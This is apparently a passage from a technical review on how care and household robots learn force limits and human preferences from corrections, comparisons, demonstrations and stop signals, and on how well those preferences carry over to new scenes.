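Success rates hide how hard a robot grips, since a robot can put a cup on a shelf successfully with ten times the force it needs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tabero*, score simulated robots on four more measures, taken while the gripper touches the object:

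- the average grip force
- the peak grip force, which is the average of the highest 5 per cent of readings
- the average applied force, which is the net force that moves or pushes the object
- the peak applied force, calculated in the same way as the peak grip force

If the left finger presses with 6 newtons and the right with 4, the grip force is twice the smaller value, or 8 newtons. The remaining 2 newtons are applied force. A robot can keep one of these forces low while the other is too high, for example by holding an egg lightly but knocking it against the pot.

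Wu and colleagues trained a model that takes camera images, touch readings and an instruction, and outputs movements and target forces. To get examples of gentle handling, they replayed existing demonstrations in simulation with the gripper's stiffness reduced to 25 or 10 per cent. They added "gently" or "softly" to the instructions for those runs, and "firmly" or "tightly" to the rest.

| Training data | Instruction | Success | Average grip | Peak grip |
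|---|---|---|---|---|
| With touch, gentle runs at 25% | Firm | 87% | 31.3 N | 61.3 N |
| | Gentle | 79% | 8.5 N | 19.9 N |
| With touch, gentle runs at 10% | Firm | 86% | 32.4 N | 62.7 N |
| | Gentle | 52% | 3.7 N | 11.4 N |
| Without touch, gentle runs at 10% | Firm | 86% | 35.8 N | 65.7 N |
| | Gentle | 87% | 34.6 N | 65.0 N |

The word "gently" had no effect on the model trained without touch data. With touch data, the robot could reduce its grip by almost three quarters and lose little reliability. When it reduced its grip by almost nine tenths, objects slipped out of the gripper and it failed nearly half the time. Even then, the peak applied force fell only from 6.9 to 5.1 newtons, so the robot held objects far more gently but bumped them almost as hard.

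Training the model to predict forces helped most. In the harder, 10 per cent setting, models that received touch readings but did not learn to predict force succeeded in about 1 per cent of gentle trials. A model that predicted force without receiving touch readings succeeded in 45 per cent, and one that did both succeeded in 52 per cent. Adeniji and colleagues found something similar in a small test, where their network lifted bread equally well when they withheld the force readings. In both systems, the gripper still needed its touch sensors to reach the predicted force.

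Words were an imprecise way to set a force. The model gripped with 14.5 newtons for "lightly" and 18.1 for "forcefully", though neither word had appeared in its training. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that it partly understands such words. But its grip for "lightly" was four times as strong as for "gently", and much closer to its grip for "forcefully". The model also learned one level of force for "gently", whoever gives the instruction, so it would still need each person's feedback to learn what they mean by it.

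A robot touching a person sometimes needs to apply a certain amount of force rather than as little as possible. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) simulates care tasks of this kind, such as scratching an itch with 3 newtons and brushing teeth with 1 newton. Each simulated person also prefers certain ranges of force and speed and dislikes repeated new contacts. The robot is given these preferences, so the tasks do not test whether it could learn them. The reward combines the preferences with task success, so the robot can trade one against the other instead of treating the preferences as limits.

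### Keeping a learned threshold below a fixed limit

A few newtons are enough for these care tasks, while the ISO/TS 15066 limits run from 65 to 220. A robot that only obeyed the standard could hurt nearly everyone it touched. One that relied only on a learned threshold could injure someone if it misheard a remark or had a faulty sensor. The two numbers do different jobs, and a robot can use both by obeying the lower one:

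$$f_{\text{allowed}}(b) = \min\big(f_{\text{learned}}(b),\; f_{\text{fixed}}(b)\big) - m$$

where m is a safety margin. If a person's learned threshold for the abdomen is 12 newtons and the fixed limit is 60, the fixed limit has no effect in normal use. If the robot mistakes several remarks for requests to press harder and the learned threshold rises to 70, the robot still allows no more than 60, less the margin. Feedback may lower the learned threshold as far as the person likes, but nothing the robot learns should raise the fixed limit.

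The fixed limit should come from the lowest credible figure for the person and the tool. For a care robot, the measured onset of pain is a better basis than the ISO/TS 15066 force limits, which refer to injury. Even the limits proposed by Behrens and colleagues are too high to use unchanged, because most people would feel pain at lower forces. Their study also tested only healthy people of working age, so older or ill patients may need even lower limits.

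The margin allows for the robot's delay in reacting. In the test by Johannsmeier and Narang, the robot checked the force ten times a second and overshot its 10-newton stopping point by 12.5 newtons. The overshoot would be smaller against soft skin, but anything close to 12.5 newtons would be too much for a robot with a threshold of 12 newtons, so it would have to move more slowly or check the force more often.

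A robot that ranks its objectives, as PrioriTouch does, also needs to keep the fixed limit out of the ranking. Otherwise, a conflict between the stomach and the shoulder could lead the robot to rank the limit for one of them lower. If no movement keeps every contact below its fixed limit, the robot should back away and leave the arm unwashed until someone changes the path or the patient's position.

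## Corrections compared with rankings of trajectories

The robot in PrioriTouch learns comfort thresholds from what patients say about its force. A designer could instead let patients push the robot's arm away, or show them two ways of washing an arm and ask which they prefer. A robot can learn a reward weight or a limit from either pushes or preferences, but they require different things of the patient, and the robot has to make different assumptions to learn from each.

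### Feedback as a choice between options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. To use their framework, a designer specifies which options the person had and which trajectory each option stands for. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

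where C is the set of options, ψ(c) is the trajectory that c stands for, r is the reward and β is how reliably the person picks the best option. With two options and β at 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

| | Comparison | Correction | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Watches two trajectories and picks one | Pushes the arm when something is wrong | Shows the whole task |
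| Options | The two trajectories | Every push they could have given | Every trajectory they could have shown |
| What a perfect answer means | The chosen trajectory is at least as good as the other | No other push at that moment would have led to a better path | No other trajectory is better |
| What the robot assumes | The person noticed the differences that matter to them | The person could have pushed in any direction | The person could have shown any trajectory |

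The robot knows the options in a comparison because it generated them, but it has to guess what options a person had when making a correction. A patient lying in bed may be able to push an arm upwards but not sideways. If the robot assumes that the patient could have pushed in any direction, it will take the upward push to mean that the patient preferred up to sideways. Jeon and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a correction or demonstration lets the person search through many options that nobody had to list, but the robot may be wrong about what those options were. Mehta and Losey give the example of a teacher who cannot reach the far side of a table. The teacher's demonstrations will all stop short, but the teacher can still choose between two trajectories that get there.

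The options a person chooses from also determine what their feedback can reveal. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. If both trajectories in a comparison end at the goal, the person's choice may reveal what they think of the rug but not how much they care about the goal. A correction reveals nothing about the goal either, because it bends the path without moving its end point. A demonstration does, because the person could have chosen a path that ended somewhere else.

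When people can give several kinds of feedback, the kind they choose is also evidence of what they want. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have pushed it probably thought no push would help enough. In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues, a robot that took this into account ruled out more rewards than one that didn't, but it had no advantage when people chose the kind of feedback at random.

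### How much one answer reveals

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) points out that a comparison of two trajectories provides at most one bit of information, because it has only two possible answers. Suppose a robot thinks a person is equally likely to want any of eight things, and the person would push it differently for each. A perfect push would show which one the person wants, whereas a perfect answer to the most informative comparison would leave four possibilities. The robot would need three comparisons to learn as much as it would from the push.

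Ranking more than two trajectories also helps. Three trajectories can be ranked in six ways, while picking the best of five has only five possible answers. In simulations in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), a robot learned as well from rankings of three trajectories as from picks of the best of five.

A correction is only this informative if the robot may assume that the person chose the best available push. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, assume less. In their analysis, the corrected trajectory only has to be better than the one it replaced. They measured how much of the space of possible weights remained after perfect feedback of each kind in a simulated problem:

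| | Five pieces of feedback | Unlimited feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed the weights most | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
| Second | Comparisons | Corrections |
| Third | Corrections | Demonstrations |
| Narrowed them least | Emergency stops | Emergency stops |

Demonstrations do best at first because each one indicates that the person prefers it to many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons do best because they can involve any two trajectories, including ones that neither the robot nor the person would choose. A correction, by contrast, always involves the trajectory the robot was following.

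The middle column matters more for people at home, who are much more likely to give five answers than an unlimited number. Corrections rank below comparisons in that column partly because Larian and colleagues model each correction as one comparison, which can't provide more than one bit. Wang and Fitzgerald instead turned each correction into dozens of comparisons. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) presents a method that uses a correction to mark out a set of desirable actions, on the grounds that a single comparison leaves most possible actions unranked. These methods extract more information by assuming more about the person, and they will learn more wrong things from a careless push.

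### The case for comparisons

Answering a comparison takes no strength or skill, and the person doesn't have to be near the robot. Merker and colleagues asked 12 people to rate the workload of answering comparisons on a screen, and compared their ratings with those of 12 others who had guided a real arm by hand to show it what it had not yet learned. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for guiding, which was not a significant difference. Without physical demand, the figures were 20.1 and 22.7. Comparisons clearly reduce physical effort, but the study does not show that they reduce mental effort. The difference in physical demand would probably be smaller for a brief push, which takes less effort than guiding an arm through a demonstration.

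The robot can also choose comparisons that fill the gaps in what it knows. A common method is to pick the pair of trajectories with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \text{average over } \theta \text{ of } H(\text{answer} \mid \theta)$$

H measures uncertainty in bits, and is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. The second is low when a person with any given weights θ would answer reliably. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict.

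A robot can carry the mug along a high path of 1.0 metre or a low path of 1.2 metres, and it considers height weights of 0 and −10 equally likely. Asking the person to choose between these paths has an expected gain of 0.23 bits. Someone with a weight of 0 doesn't care about height and finds the paths nearly equal, so their answer is close to random. If the low path were 2.5 metres long, this person would choose it only 18 per cent of the time, while someone with a weight of −10 would choose it 82 per cent of the time. The expected gain would rise to 0.31 bits, even though the person weighs path length the same way as before.

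An older method chooses questions that rule out as many candidate rewards as possible whatever the answer is. Bıyık and colleagues show that this can produce questions people can't answer reliably. A self-driving car learning how fast to merge, between 20 and 30 miles per hour, might ask whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1. The answer would halve the range if people could tell the two speeds apart. Since they can't, the information gain is close to zero, and a robot that maximizes information gain asks something else.

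Merker and colleagues target the questions at features that a person neglected in earlier demonstrations. Their robot identifies these features from the demonstrations, discards what it had inferred about them and keeps its other inferences before asking its questions. In simulation, the learned reward was 13.0 per cent better than with standard questions after five comparisons and 11.3 per cent better after ten.

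They also tested this on the 12 people who rated the workload. Before some sets of questions, the robot named the feature it was unsure about. Both the targeted questions and these explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and the explanations made the questions easier to answer. However, the experimenters told the robot which feature had been neglected, so the results do not include the errors it would make in identifying that feature itself.

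Explanations can also leave out how much one feature matters relative to another. One participant, asked to concentrate on a single feature, was unsure how much to prioritise it over the others. In some simulations, the learned reward improved over the first few explained questions and then got worse. The answers showed how the person felt about distance from the laptop, for example, but not how much of that distance they would give up to keep the mug upright.

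Without explanations, people may not understand why a robot asks a particular question. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) warn in *Here's What I've Learned* that informative questions can seem arbitrary or misleading to the person answering them. Researchers have paid less attention to this problem than to accuracy. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work on learning from rankings as focused mainly on the final result, and also evaluates how people perceive the teaching.

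### What the DemPref study found

Palan and colleagues' DemPref method estimates the weights roughly from a demonstration, then refines them with comparisons. In three simulated tasks, a robot that started with one demonstration learned as much from 10 comparisons as a robot without a demonstration learned from 20 to 35.

Fifteen people then taught a real arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its gripper low. Each person trained the robot twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Palan and colleagues had chosen these numbers so that a simulated person would teach the robot about equally well either way. Participants gave demonstrations by steering the arm with a keyboard. Afterwards they watched each trained robot do the task in a new layout.

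Participants judged the DemPref robot significantly better at the task, and significantly more of them wanted to use DemPref again (p = 0.0201 for both). They did not find it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so 15 questions meant more than 11 minutes of waiting, and several participants complained about the wait. One also found it hard to tell the purpose of the questions.

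The result partly reflects the use of a keyboard to control the arm. Many participants struggled to steer it, and the robot could learn little from five poor demonstrations. People might give better demonstrations by guiding an arm by hand. The study also did not test physical corrections, so it supports adding comparisons to a demonstration but not using comparisons instead of corrections.

Palan and colleagues noticed that many of the robots trained on demonstrations alone did not try to reach the goal. Some had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one new layout the block was closer, and the penalty for approaching it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. This problem was much less severe with DemPref. Palan and colleagues suggest that comparisons may be more robust to poorly designed features and to a lack of varied training, but they left a proper test to future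 work.

Mehta and Losey later tested DemPref with 500 simulated people, who each gave one demonstration and ten comparisons. When the robot's model lacked one of the three features that mattered, its behaviour got worse as it received more answers, because it interpreted every answer in terms of the other two. Comparisons may help when a robot has weighted its features badly, but they don't make up for a missing feature.

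### The case for corrections

If both trajectories in a comparison are bad, the robot has to keep presenting new comparisons until it generates a good trajectory. With a correction, the person supplies a better trajectory, which the robot can use during the task. If an arm takes 15 seconds to carry a cup to a table, it will arrive before DemPref has generated its first question.

People also decide what to correct. A robot that chooses which trajectories to have ranked picks ones that differ in features it already has, so it is unlikely to discover that someone cares about anything else. A push that none of the robot's features explains can at least lower its confidence, as in the method by Bobu and colleagues.

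Mehta and Losey test the two kinds of feedback most directly. Their method trains one neural network on demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, so they could change the feedback and keep the learner the same. Fifteen simulated people taught a simulated arm to carry coffee close to a table or around a laptop, and gave six pieces of feedback each time. Regret was lower when the robot learned from six corrections than from six comparisons or six demonstrations. Replacing half of the corrections with comparisons increased regret. The best result came from using two of each kind of feedback, including demonstrations.

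They say corrections work well because each one responds to what the robot has learned so far, while the demonstrations all came before it had learned anything. Their learner also gets more information from a correction than from a comparison, which adds just one pair. It assumes that the person's replacement is better than both the old stretch of trajectory and slightly distorted copies of the replacement.

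This test was easier for corrections than it would be with real people, because the simulated people chose their corrections to optimise the true reward. A real push often changes things the person didn't mean to change. Comparing six corrections with six rankings also assumes that a push takes as much effort as a click.

In a study with 15 participants, Mehta and Losey gave their unified method demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. They compared it with three methods that learned from demonstrations alone or from demonstrations and comparisons. Each participant taught one of three tasks. The unified method had significantly less regret than all three other methods in one task and than two of them in the other tasks. The study does not separate the effect of corrections from the effect of the learning algorithm. Participants did not find it significantly easier to give feedback to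 the unified method, and they did not report a stronger preference for giving several kinds of feedback.

The advantage of the neural network disappears when the designer knows the features. A Bayesian learner built on the framework of Jeon and colleagues, with all the features and all three kinds of feedback, did about as well as the network (p = 0.548). With all its features, DemPref did significantly better than the network. Mehta and Losey found much the same with methods that learn weights from demonstrations and corrections:

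| Task | All features known | One feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the table | No significant difference | Network better than one of the two older methods |
| Avoid the laptop | One older method better than the network | Network better than both |
| Keep the cup upright | Both older methods better than the network | Network better than both |

A designer who can list what people will care about should use that list, whichever kind of feedback they collect. If the list is likely to be incomplete, using a more flexible learner may matter more than choosing between physical corrections and rankings.

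### Letting the robot choose what to ask for

The framework of Jeon and colleagues lets a robot compare all kinds of feedback on one scale and work out which would teach it most at any moment. In their tests of demonstrations and comparisons in simulated grid worlds, demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. Bıyık and colleagues proved that asking for demonstrations first yields the most information. This is because a robot can adapt its questions to a demonstration it has seen, but the person giving a demonstration does not adapt it to what the robot needs to know.

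*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) lets a robot choose among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no answers. Before each of 20 requests, the robot estimates the information gain from each available kind of feedback and asks for the most informative one. In one simulated problem, it had to estimate eight weights and could not ask for demonstrations. It asked for corrections the first 14 to 18 times and for comparisons after that. In the other three problems, it asked for one demonstration and then almost entirely for comparisons. On average, it learned more accurate weights than robots that used only one kind of feedback or followed a fixed order.

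The robot can also take the person's effort into account. Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned a cost of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a yes-or-no answer, and divided the information gain by the logarithm of the cost. The logarithm shrinks the differences between costs. A correction's cost is 50 per cent higher than a comparison's, but it only has to provide 18 per cent more information for the robot to prefer it. Including the costs still led the robot to ask more yes-or-no questions.

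These effort values are guesses and would be very different for a person who can't lift their arm. The simulated teacher also made no mistakes. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that real mistakes would affect each kind of feedback differently, since a slightly poor demonstration is still useful but a wrong yes-or-no answer conveys the opposite of what the person meant.

A larger simulation study also found that no type of feedback was always best. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six types of feedback in ten environments, mostly walking robots and driving. Scores for typical situations, and comparisons between such situations, generally worked best, but demonstrations did better for a simulated swimmer. The corrections came from trained programs that replaced part of a trajectory with a better one, and each model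 learned from 10,000 examples, which is more pushes than any household robot will receive.

These results suggest starting with corrections or a demonstration to get the robot close to what the person wants, then using comparisons to settle the remaining trade-offs. Comparisons are a better starting point if the person can't touch the arm or the robot isn't installed yet. Corrections suit a person who is next to the arm anyway and can see what is wrong.

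### Finding a force limit

None of these studies compared corrections with rankings for learning a force limit. Their robots mostly learned about things people can see, such as distances, heights and angles, so the choice between the two methods for force has to be based on what a correction or a ranking would mean.

If a patient prefers a wipe with 5 newtons of force to one with 8, they may find 8 newtons unacceptable, find both forces comfortable but like the gentler one better, or find both too hard. The opposite choice reveals more when 5 newtons is known to be acceptable. If the patient then chooses 8 because it is quicker, 8 is acceptable too.

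A rejected trajectory is even harder to interpret if it differs from the alternative in several ways. In the user study for *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), some participants rejected paths that broke both a minor and a major constraint. They would have accepted a path that broke only the minor one, but the system could not learn this from their choices. A patient might likewise reject a wipe that uses 8 newtons and twists their elbow, even if they don't mind the force.

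Ranking one trajectory above another does not show whether either is acceptable. The designer can avoid this ambiguity by offering "stop" as the alternative. Jeon and colleagues treat an off switch as this kind of choice, between letting the robot continue and keeping it where it is. A patient who stops a wipe at 8 newtons shows that they find it worse than no further wiping, which they would not show by ranking a 5-newton wipe above it.

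#### What people can judge from video

Comparisons are appealing largely because trajectories can be shown on a screen, but this is a poor way to show force. If a patient's abdomen gives way by 1 millimetre per newton, a wipe at 8 newtons sinks only 3 millimetres deeper than one at 5. Viewers might notice a dent in the skin or a patient who flinches, but they would have trouble telling the two wipes apart. Displaying the force in newtons would help few people. None of the studies above tested how well people judge contact force from video.

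The patient would therefore have to feel both wipes, and comparisons would lose their safety advantage. Merker and colleagues showed their trajectories in simulation because running arbitrary ones on a real arm is unsafe. A filter that blocked the dangerous ones would also block the examples people reject. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found in *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* that three leading robot reward models over-rewarded behaviour that people would penalise, including unsafe contact. They attribute this to training mostly on successes, and found that even a modest amount of data from real bad behaviour helped. For a force limit, bad behaviour means pressing too hard on someone, so the robot should do it as rarely and as slightly as possible.

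#### Searching with yes-or-no answers

Suppose the robot presses, the patient says whether the force is acceptable, and their limit is 12 newtons. The robot starts with a possible range of 0 to 40 newtons. The fastest search tries the middle of the remaining range each time, so the robot presses with 20 newtons (too much), 10 (acceptable), 15 (too much), 12.5 (too much), 11.25 (acceptable) and 11.875 (acceptable). These six trials locate the limit to within 1 newton, but half of them exceed it.

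| Search | Trials | Trials above the limit | Highest force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the range each time | 6 | 3 | 20 N |
| Rise by 1 N each time | 13 | 1 | 13 N |
| Rise by 5 N, then by 1 N from the last acceptable force | 6 | 2 | 15 N |

Halving the range gains the most information according to the formula for information gain, because each answer provides a full bit. But the formula leaves out the patient's discomfort. On the abdomen, the first trial could already hurt, based on the pain model of Behrens and colleagues. Raising the force in steps of 1 newton exceeds the limit only once, and by no more than 1 newton, but it takes 31 trials for someone with a limit of 30 newtons. For the patient in this example, the mixed search takes as few trials as halving and is gentler.

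Halving is also sensitive to mistakes. If the patient absent-mindedly accepted 15 newtons, the robot would never again try a lower force and would end up with a limit between 15 and 15.6 newtons. The patient could make the same mistake with a robot that raises the force in small steps, but the next step would give them another chance to object before the force had risen much further.

#### Searching with stops and pushes

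The robot could also press steadily harder until the patient stops it, as Behrens and colleagues did to measure pain thresholds. If the force rises by 1 newton per second and the patient reacts within half a second, the robot finds the limit in a single press that peaks at 12.5 newtons. This takes less time than most of the searches in the table, and the patient only has to press a switch or say "stop".

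A push could give both an upper and a lower bound on the patient's limit. Suppose the robot presses with 16 newtons and the patient lifts the arm until the force drops to 11. If they pushed because 16 was too much and let the arm settle where it was comfortable, the limit lies between 11 and 16. That narrows the original range of 40 newtons to 5, as much as three perfect yes-or-no answers would. The robot needs sensors that separate the patient's push from the contact force, and the patient has to be strong enough to lift the arm.

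The robot also has to assume the right reason for the push. The cutting method of Xie and colleagues assumes that people push before a limit is crossed, so it would treat 16 newtons as allowed and permanently rule out the patient's true limit of 12. People can often see a position violation coming and push in time, but they usually can't see a force coming, so a robot that learns force limits should treat the force that made someone push as already too high.

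## Whether what was learned holds for new objects, places and people

After people correct a robot in one kitchen, it will eventually carry a different cup past a different object, in another room or for another person. Its behavior then depends largely on what it stored from the corrections.

### One push stored in four ways

Suppose a robot carries a full cup of coffee across a table, and its planned path crosses a laptop. A person pushes the arm aside so that the cup passes 30 centimetres from the laptop. The robot could store this push as:

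- a bent path, which is a list of positions to move through
- an adjusted policy, which is a neural network trained to repeat the person's action in scenes that look similar
- a reward weight on closeness to the laptop
- a limit that keeps the cup at least 30 centimetres from the laptop

The next day, one thing about the scene is different:

| What the robot stored | The laptop has moved | A phone lies where the laptop was | The cup is empty |
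|---|---|---|---|
| Bent path | Avoids the old spot and may cross the laptop | Avoids the phone by luck | Makes a needless detour |
| Adjusted policy | Depends on the training examples | Depends on the training examples | Depends on the training examples |
| Reward weight | Avoids the laptop | May cross the phone | Makes a needless detour |
| Limit | Avoids the laptop | May cross the phone | Makes a needless detour |

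The weight and the limit still work when the laptop moves because the robot measures distance from the laptop's current position. They don't protect the phone, because the feature is distance from a laptop. If the designer had chosen distance from the nearest electronic device, the same push would have protected both. So the designer's choice of feature, made before anyone touches the robot, partly determines what a correction will carry over to.

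If going around the laptop takes much longer in the new scene, the robot with the weight may carry the coffee over the laptop, while the robot with the limit takes the long way. But if someone wants their coffee 20 centimetres from the laptop, the robot with the limit can't deliver it there.

### Why one scene is not enough

If the laptop never moves, the cup's distance from the laptop always equals its distance from the spot where the laptop sits. A reward for avoiding the laptop and a reward for avoiding that spot then explain every push, demonstration and comparison equally well, so more feedback from the same scene doesn't help distinguish them.

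Moving the laptop makes the two rewards distinguishable, because someone who cares about the laptop would now choose a different path from someone who cares about its old location.

Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, use this idea to choose comparisons. Their method changes the simulated scene as well as the trajectories it shows:

1. It proposes a scene, such as a new arrangement of objects on a table.
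2. It draws possible reward weights from its current belief and keeps a set that differ widely.
3. It plans the best trajectory for each set of weights in that scene.
4. It finds the pair of trajectories with the highest expected information gain.
5. It uses the result to propose a more informative scene, and after several rounds it shows the person the best pair it has found.

Each trajectory is the best one for some set of weights, so choosing between two trajectories is close to choosing between two rewards.

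Tung and colleagues first tested CRED on ten simulated people with different wishes. The tasks were landing a spacecraft in varying wind, carrying coffee over a table with movable objects, and delivering food along streets with varying surfaces. The correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 respectively, where 1 is perfect. A method that kept to one scene and planned from its average estimate levelled off at around 0.6. Without the scene changes, CRED learned more slowly or ended up less accurate.

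Then 25 people answered six comparisons per task with each of three methods:

| Median result | CRED | Random trajectories in random scenes | Average estimate in one scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED was significantly more accurate in every case except against random scenes in the coffee task. The experimenters had told participants to prefer avoiding electronics in one task and asphalt roads in the other. They calculated the correlation over many combinations of feature values, so the result shows that the weights hold for unfamiliar combinations, but not whether they hold for unfamiliar kinds of object. In the coffee task the features were groups (fruit, accessories and electronics), so a weight learned from a laptop would apply to a phone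 only because the designers had put both in the electronics group.

CRED learns from comparisons on a screen. A person pushes a robot in whatever scene they are both in, and the robot can't rearrange the table first. After the push, however, the robot could ask about an imagined scene in which the laptop is somewhere else.

### Correcting the scene instead of the robot

People can also vary the scene themselves. In the method by Ngui and colleagues, the robot replays the same motion while a person moves virtual objects until the motion becomes acceptable. The arm's path, speed and posture stay the same, so only the moved objects can explain why the motion became acceptable. People can also use this method to express wishes they couldn't convey by pushing the robot, such as wanting a cup on the table to be farther from the laptop.

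The robot learns from these edits as it would from feature traces, in which people lead the arm from where a feature is strongest to where it is weakest. Ngui and colleagues tried several neural networks. Their "relational" model represents each object by its position relative to the gripper, its type, and attributes such as open, fragile or hot. Moving the laptop 20 centimetres to the left then changes the network's input in the same way as moving the gripper 20 centimetres to the right, so the network can learn from either. Their graph models instead infer the relations between objects from the layout of the scene.

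They tested these models in three scenarios, with five runs for each number of traces:

| What the robot had to learn | Traces that moved the robot | Traces that moved objects |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | All models learned it | The relational model learned it, and the graph models marked too wide an area |
| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | No model learned it | The relational model learned it, and the graph models marked too wide an area |
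| Avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup | The graph models made almost no error with a closed cup | Not tested |

When only the robot moved in the scenario with the cup beside the laptop, every model marked the area where the two objects had stood, regardless of which one mattered. The original feature-trace method, which is not in the table, could not link the feature to the laptop even when the laptop moved. It also could not distinguish open cups from closed ones, because it receives no information about an object's attributes.

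The open-cup scenario resembles the empty-cup problem. The robot solved it only because the traces included equal numbers of examples with an open cup and with a closed cup, for which distance didn't matter. Someone who pushes a robot carrying a full cup is unlikely to also show it what to do with an empty one.

Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, so there is no evidence yet that other people would know when to move the laptop and when to move the arm. They plan a user study.

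### Attaching a preference to an object

In *Learning from Physical Human Feedback*, Shek, Su and colleagues (2022) have the robot learn a preference about an object from a person's push. Part of their network describes how objects in general can attract the arm, repel it or determine its orientation. They train this part beforehand on computer-generated paths. Each object also has a few numbers that determine which of these effects it has, and the robot changes only these numbers after a push. A push away from a laptop would therefore make the robot avoid that laptop wherever it stands. The robot would ignore a phone at first and need a separate push to learn how to treat it.

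In their experiment, an arm carrying cans had to learn to bring each can close to an inspector and turn it so that the inspector could scan the label. They corrected the robot in one scene and tested it in five others:

| What the robot learned | Corrections | Same scene | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object preferences | 1 | Low error | Low error |
| Weights on exactly the right features | 1 | Lowest error | Lowest error |
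| Weights with many irrelevant features | 1 | Wrong orientation | Wrong orientation |
| Neural-network reward (Mehta and Losey) | 10 | Low error | High error |

When given exactly the right features, the original update rule learned the weights that carried over best of all. It did badly when it had to choose among features for five irrelevant objects and 180 possible orientations. The neural network had ten corrections, but they all came from one scene, and the reward it learned worked only in that scene.

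With the object method, the arm was sometimes so strongly attracted to the inspector that it never reached its goal, and Shek and colleagues had to add a planner that forced it to get there. A learned attraction is traded off against the task, so it can outweigh the task in a new scene, just as a badly chosen weight can.

### Preferences that depend on the situation

An object can also matter more at some times than at others. A person may want the arm to keep away from a hot stove but not care when the stove is cold. If the robot used an ordinary weight on closeness to the stove, it would have to learn a new one each time the temperature changed.

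Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, leave the weight alone and change the feature. In their method, the reward is

$$R(s) = \theta_1 \phi'_1(s) + \theta_2 \phi'_2(s) + \dots, \qquad \phi'_i(s) = f_i\big(\phi_i(s),\, s\big)$$

Here s is the whole situation, including the stove's heat and how full the cup is. The function f_i adjusts the ordinary feature φ_i to that situation, producing a "calibrated feature" φ'_i.

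Suppose closeness and heat both run from 0 to 1, f multiplies them, and the weight is −2. At a closeness of 0.8, the stove reduces the reward by 1.6 when it is fully hot, by 0.48 at a heat of 0.3, and by nothing when it is off. The weight is the same in all three cases, so if the person's priorities change, the robot can keep f and learn only new weights.

In practice f is a neural network, and people train it by answering questions about one feature at a time. They compare two situations and say in which one the robot respects the feature better, or that there is no difference. If a full cup is close to the laptop in one situation and an empty cup is close to it in the other, most people would pick the one with the empty cup.

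In simulations, a robot arm carrying blocks, cups or utensils learned ten new rewards after this training. With 5 to 10 ordinary comparisons, it was up to 15 per cent more accurate than the best alternative, and it needed a tenth as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy. But training one feature first takes 100 answers, and training three takes 300, so the training is worthwhile only if the robot will use the features for many tasks.

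Twelve people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness and the stove's heat should affect its distance from a person and from the stove. After 25 answers, they rated the calibrated features significantly closer to what they wanted than the ordinary ones. Ratings improved again at 50 answers and then levelled off.

The method did worst with the empty cup. In simulations, the robot failed to learn that distance stops mattering when the cup is empty or the stove is off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues explain that random questions rarely cover such situations well. The problem did not appear in the user study, which used a few fixed levels of heat and sharpness.

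Calibrated features change the strength of a preference and do not set a limit, but a limit could also depend on the situation. For example, the robot might have to keep a full cup 30 centimetres from a laptop but be free to carry an empty one over it. Mistaking an empty cup for a full one would lead to a short detour, while the opposite mistake could ruin the laptop. The robot should therefore keep to the stricter limit until it is sure the cup is empty.

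### Training a policy on interventions

Developers of large robot models usually train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, without using features and rewards to represent individual preferences. When the robot makes a mistake, a person takes over, usually by remote control, and the person's actions become training data. Nobody has to list features in advance, but the data doesn't include the reason the person took over.

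Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, train such a model on demonstrations, its own attempts and takeovers by experts. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{last step of a successful attempt} \\ -C & \text{last step of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{any other step} \end{cases}$$

where C is a large number. A second network learns to predict how much longer the task will take, and training uses its predictions to label actions as good or bad. People's corrections always get the label "good".

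The robot learned to assemble cardboard boxes from 600 unaided attempts and 360 attempts with takeovers in each of two rounds, and the number of boxes it assembled per hour doubled. Takeovers were not essential to such gains, since the robot folded 50 per cent more T-shirts and shorts per hour after two rounds of practice without any. It also folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours.

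This reward depends only on success and time. In the espresso task, spilling the coffee counts as a failure, so the reward discourages it. Pressing twice as hard as necessary or passing close to someone's face doesn't affect the reward unless the people rating the attempts count it as a failure.

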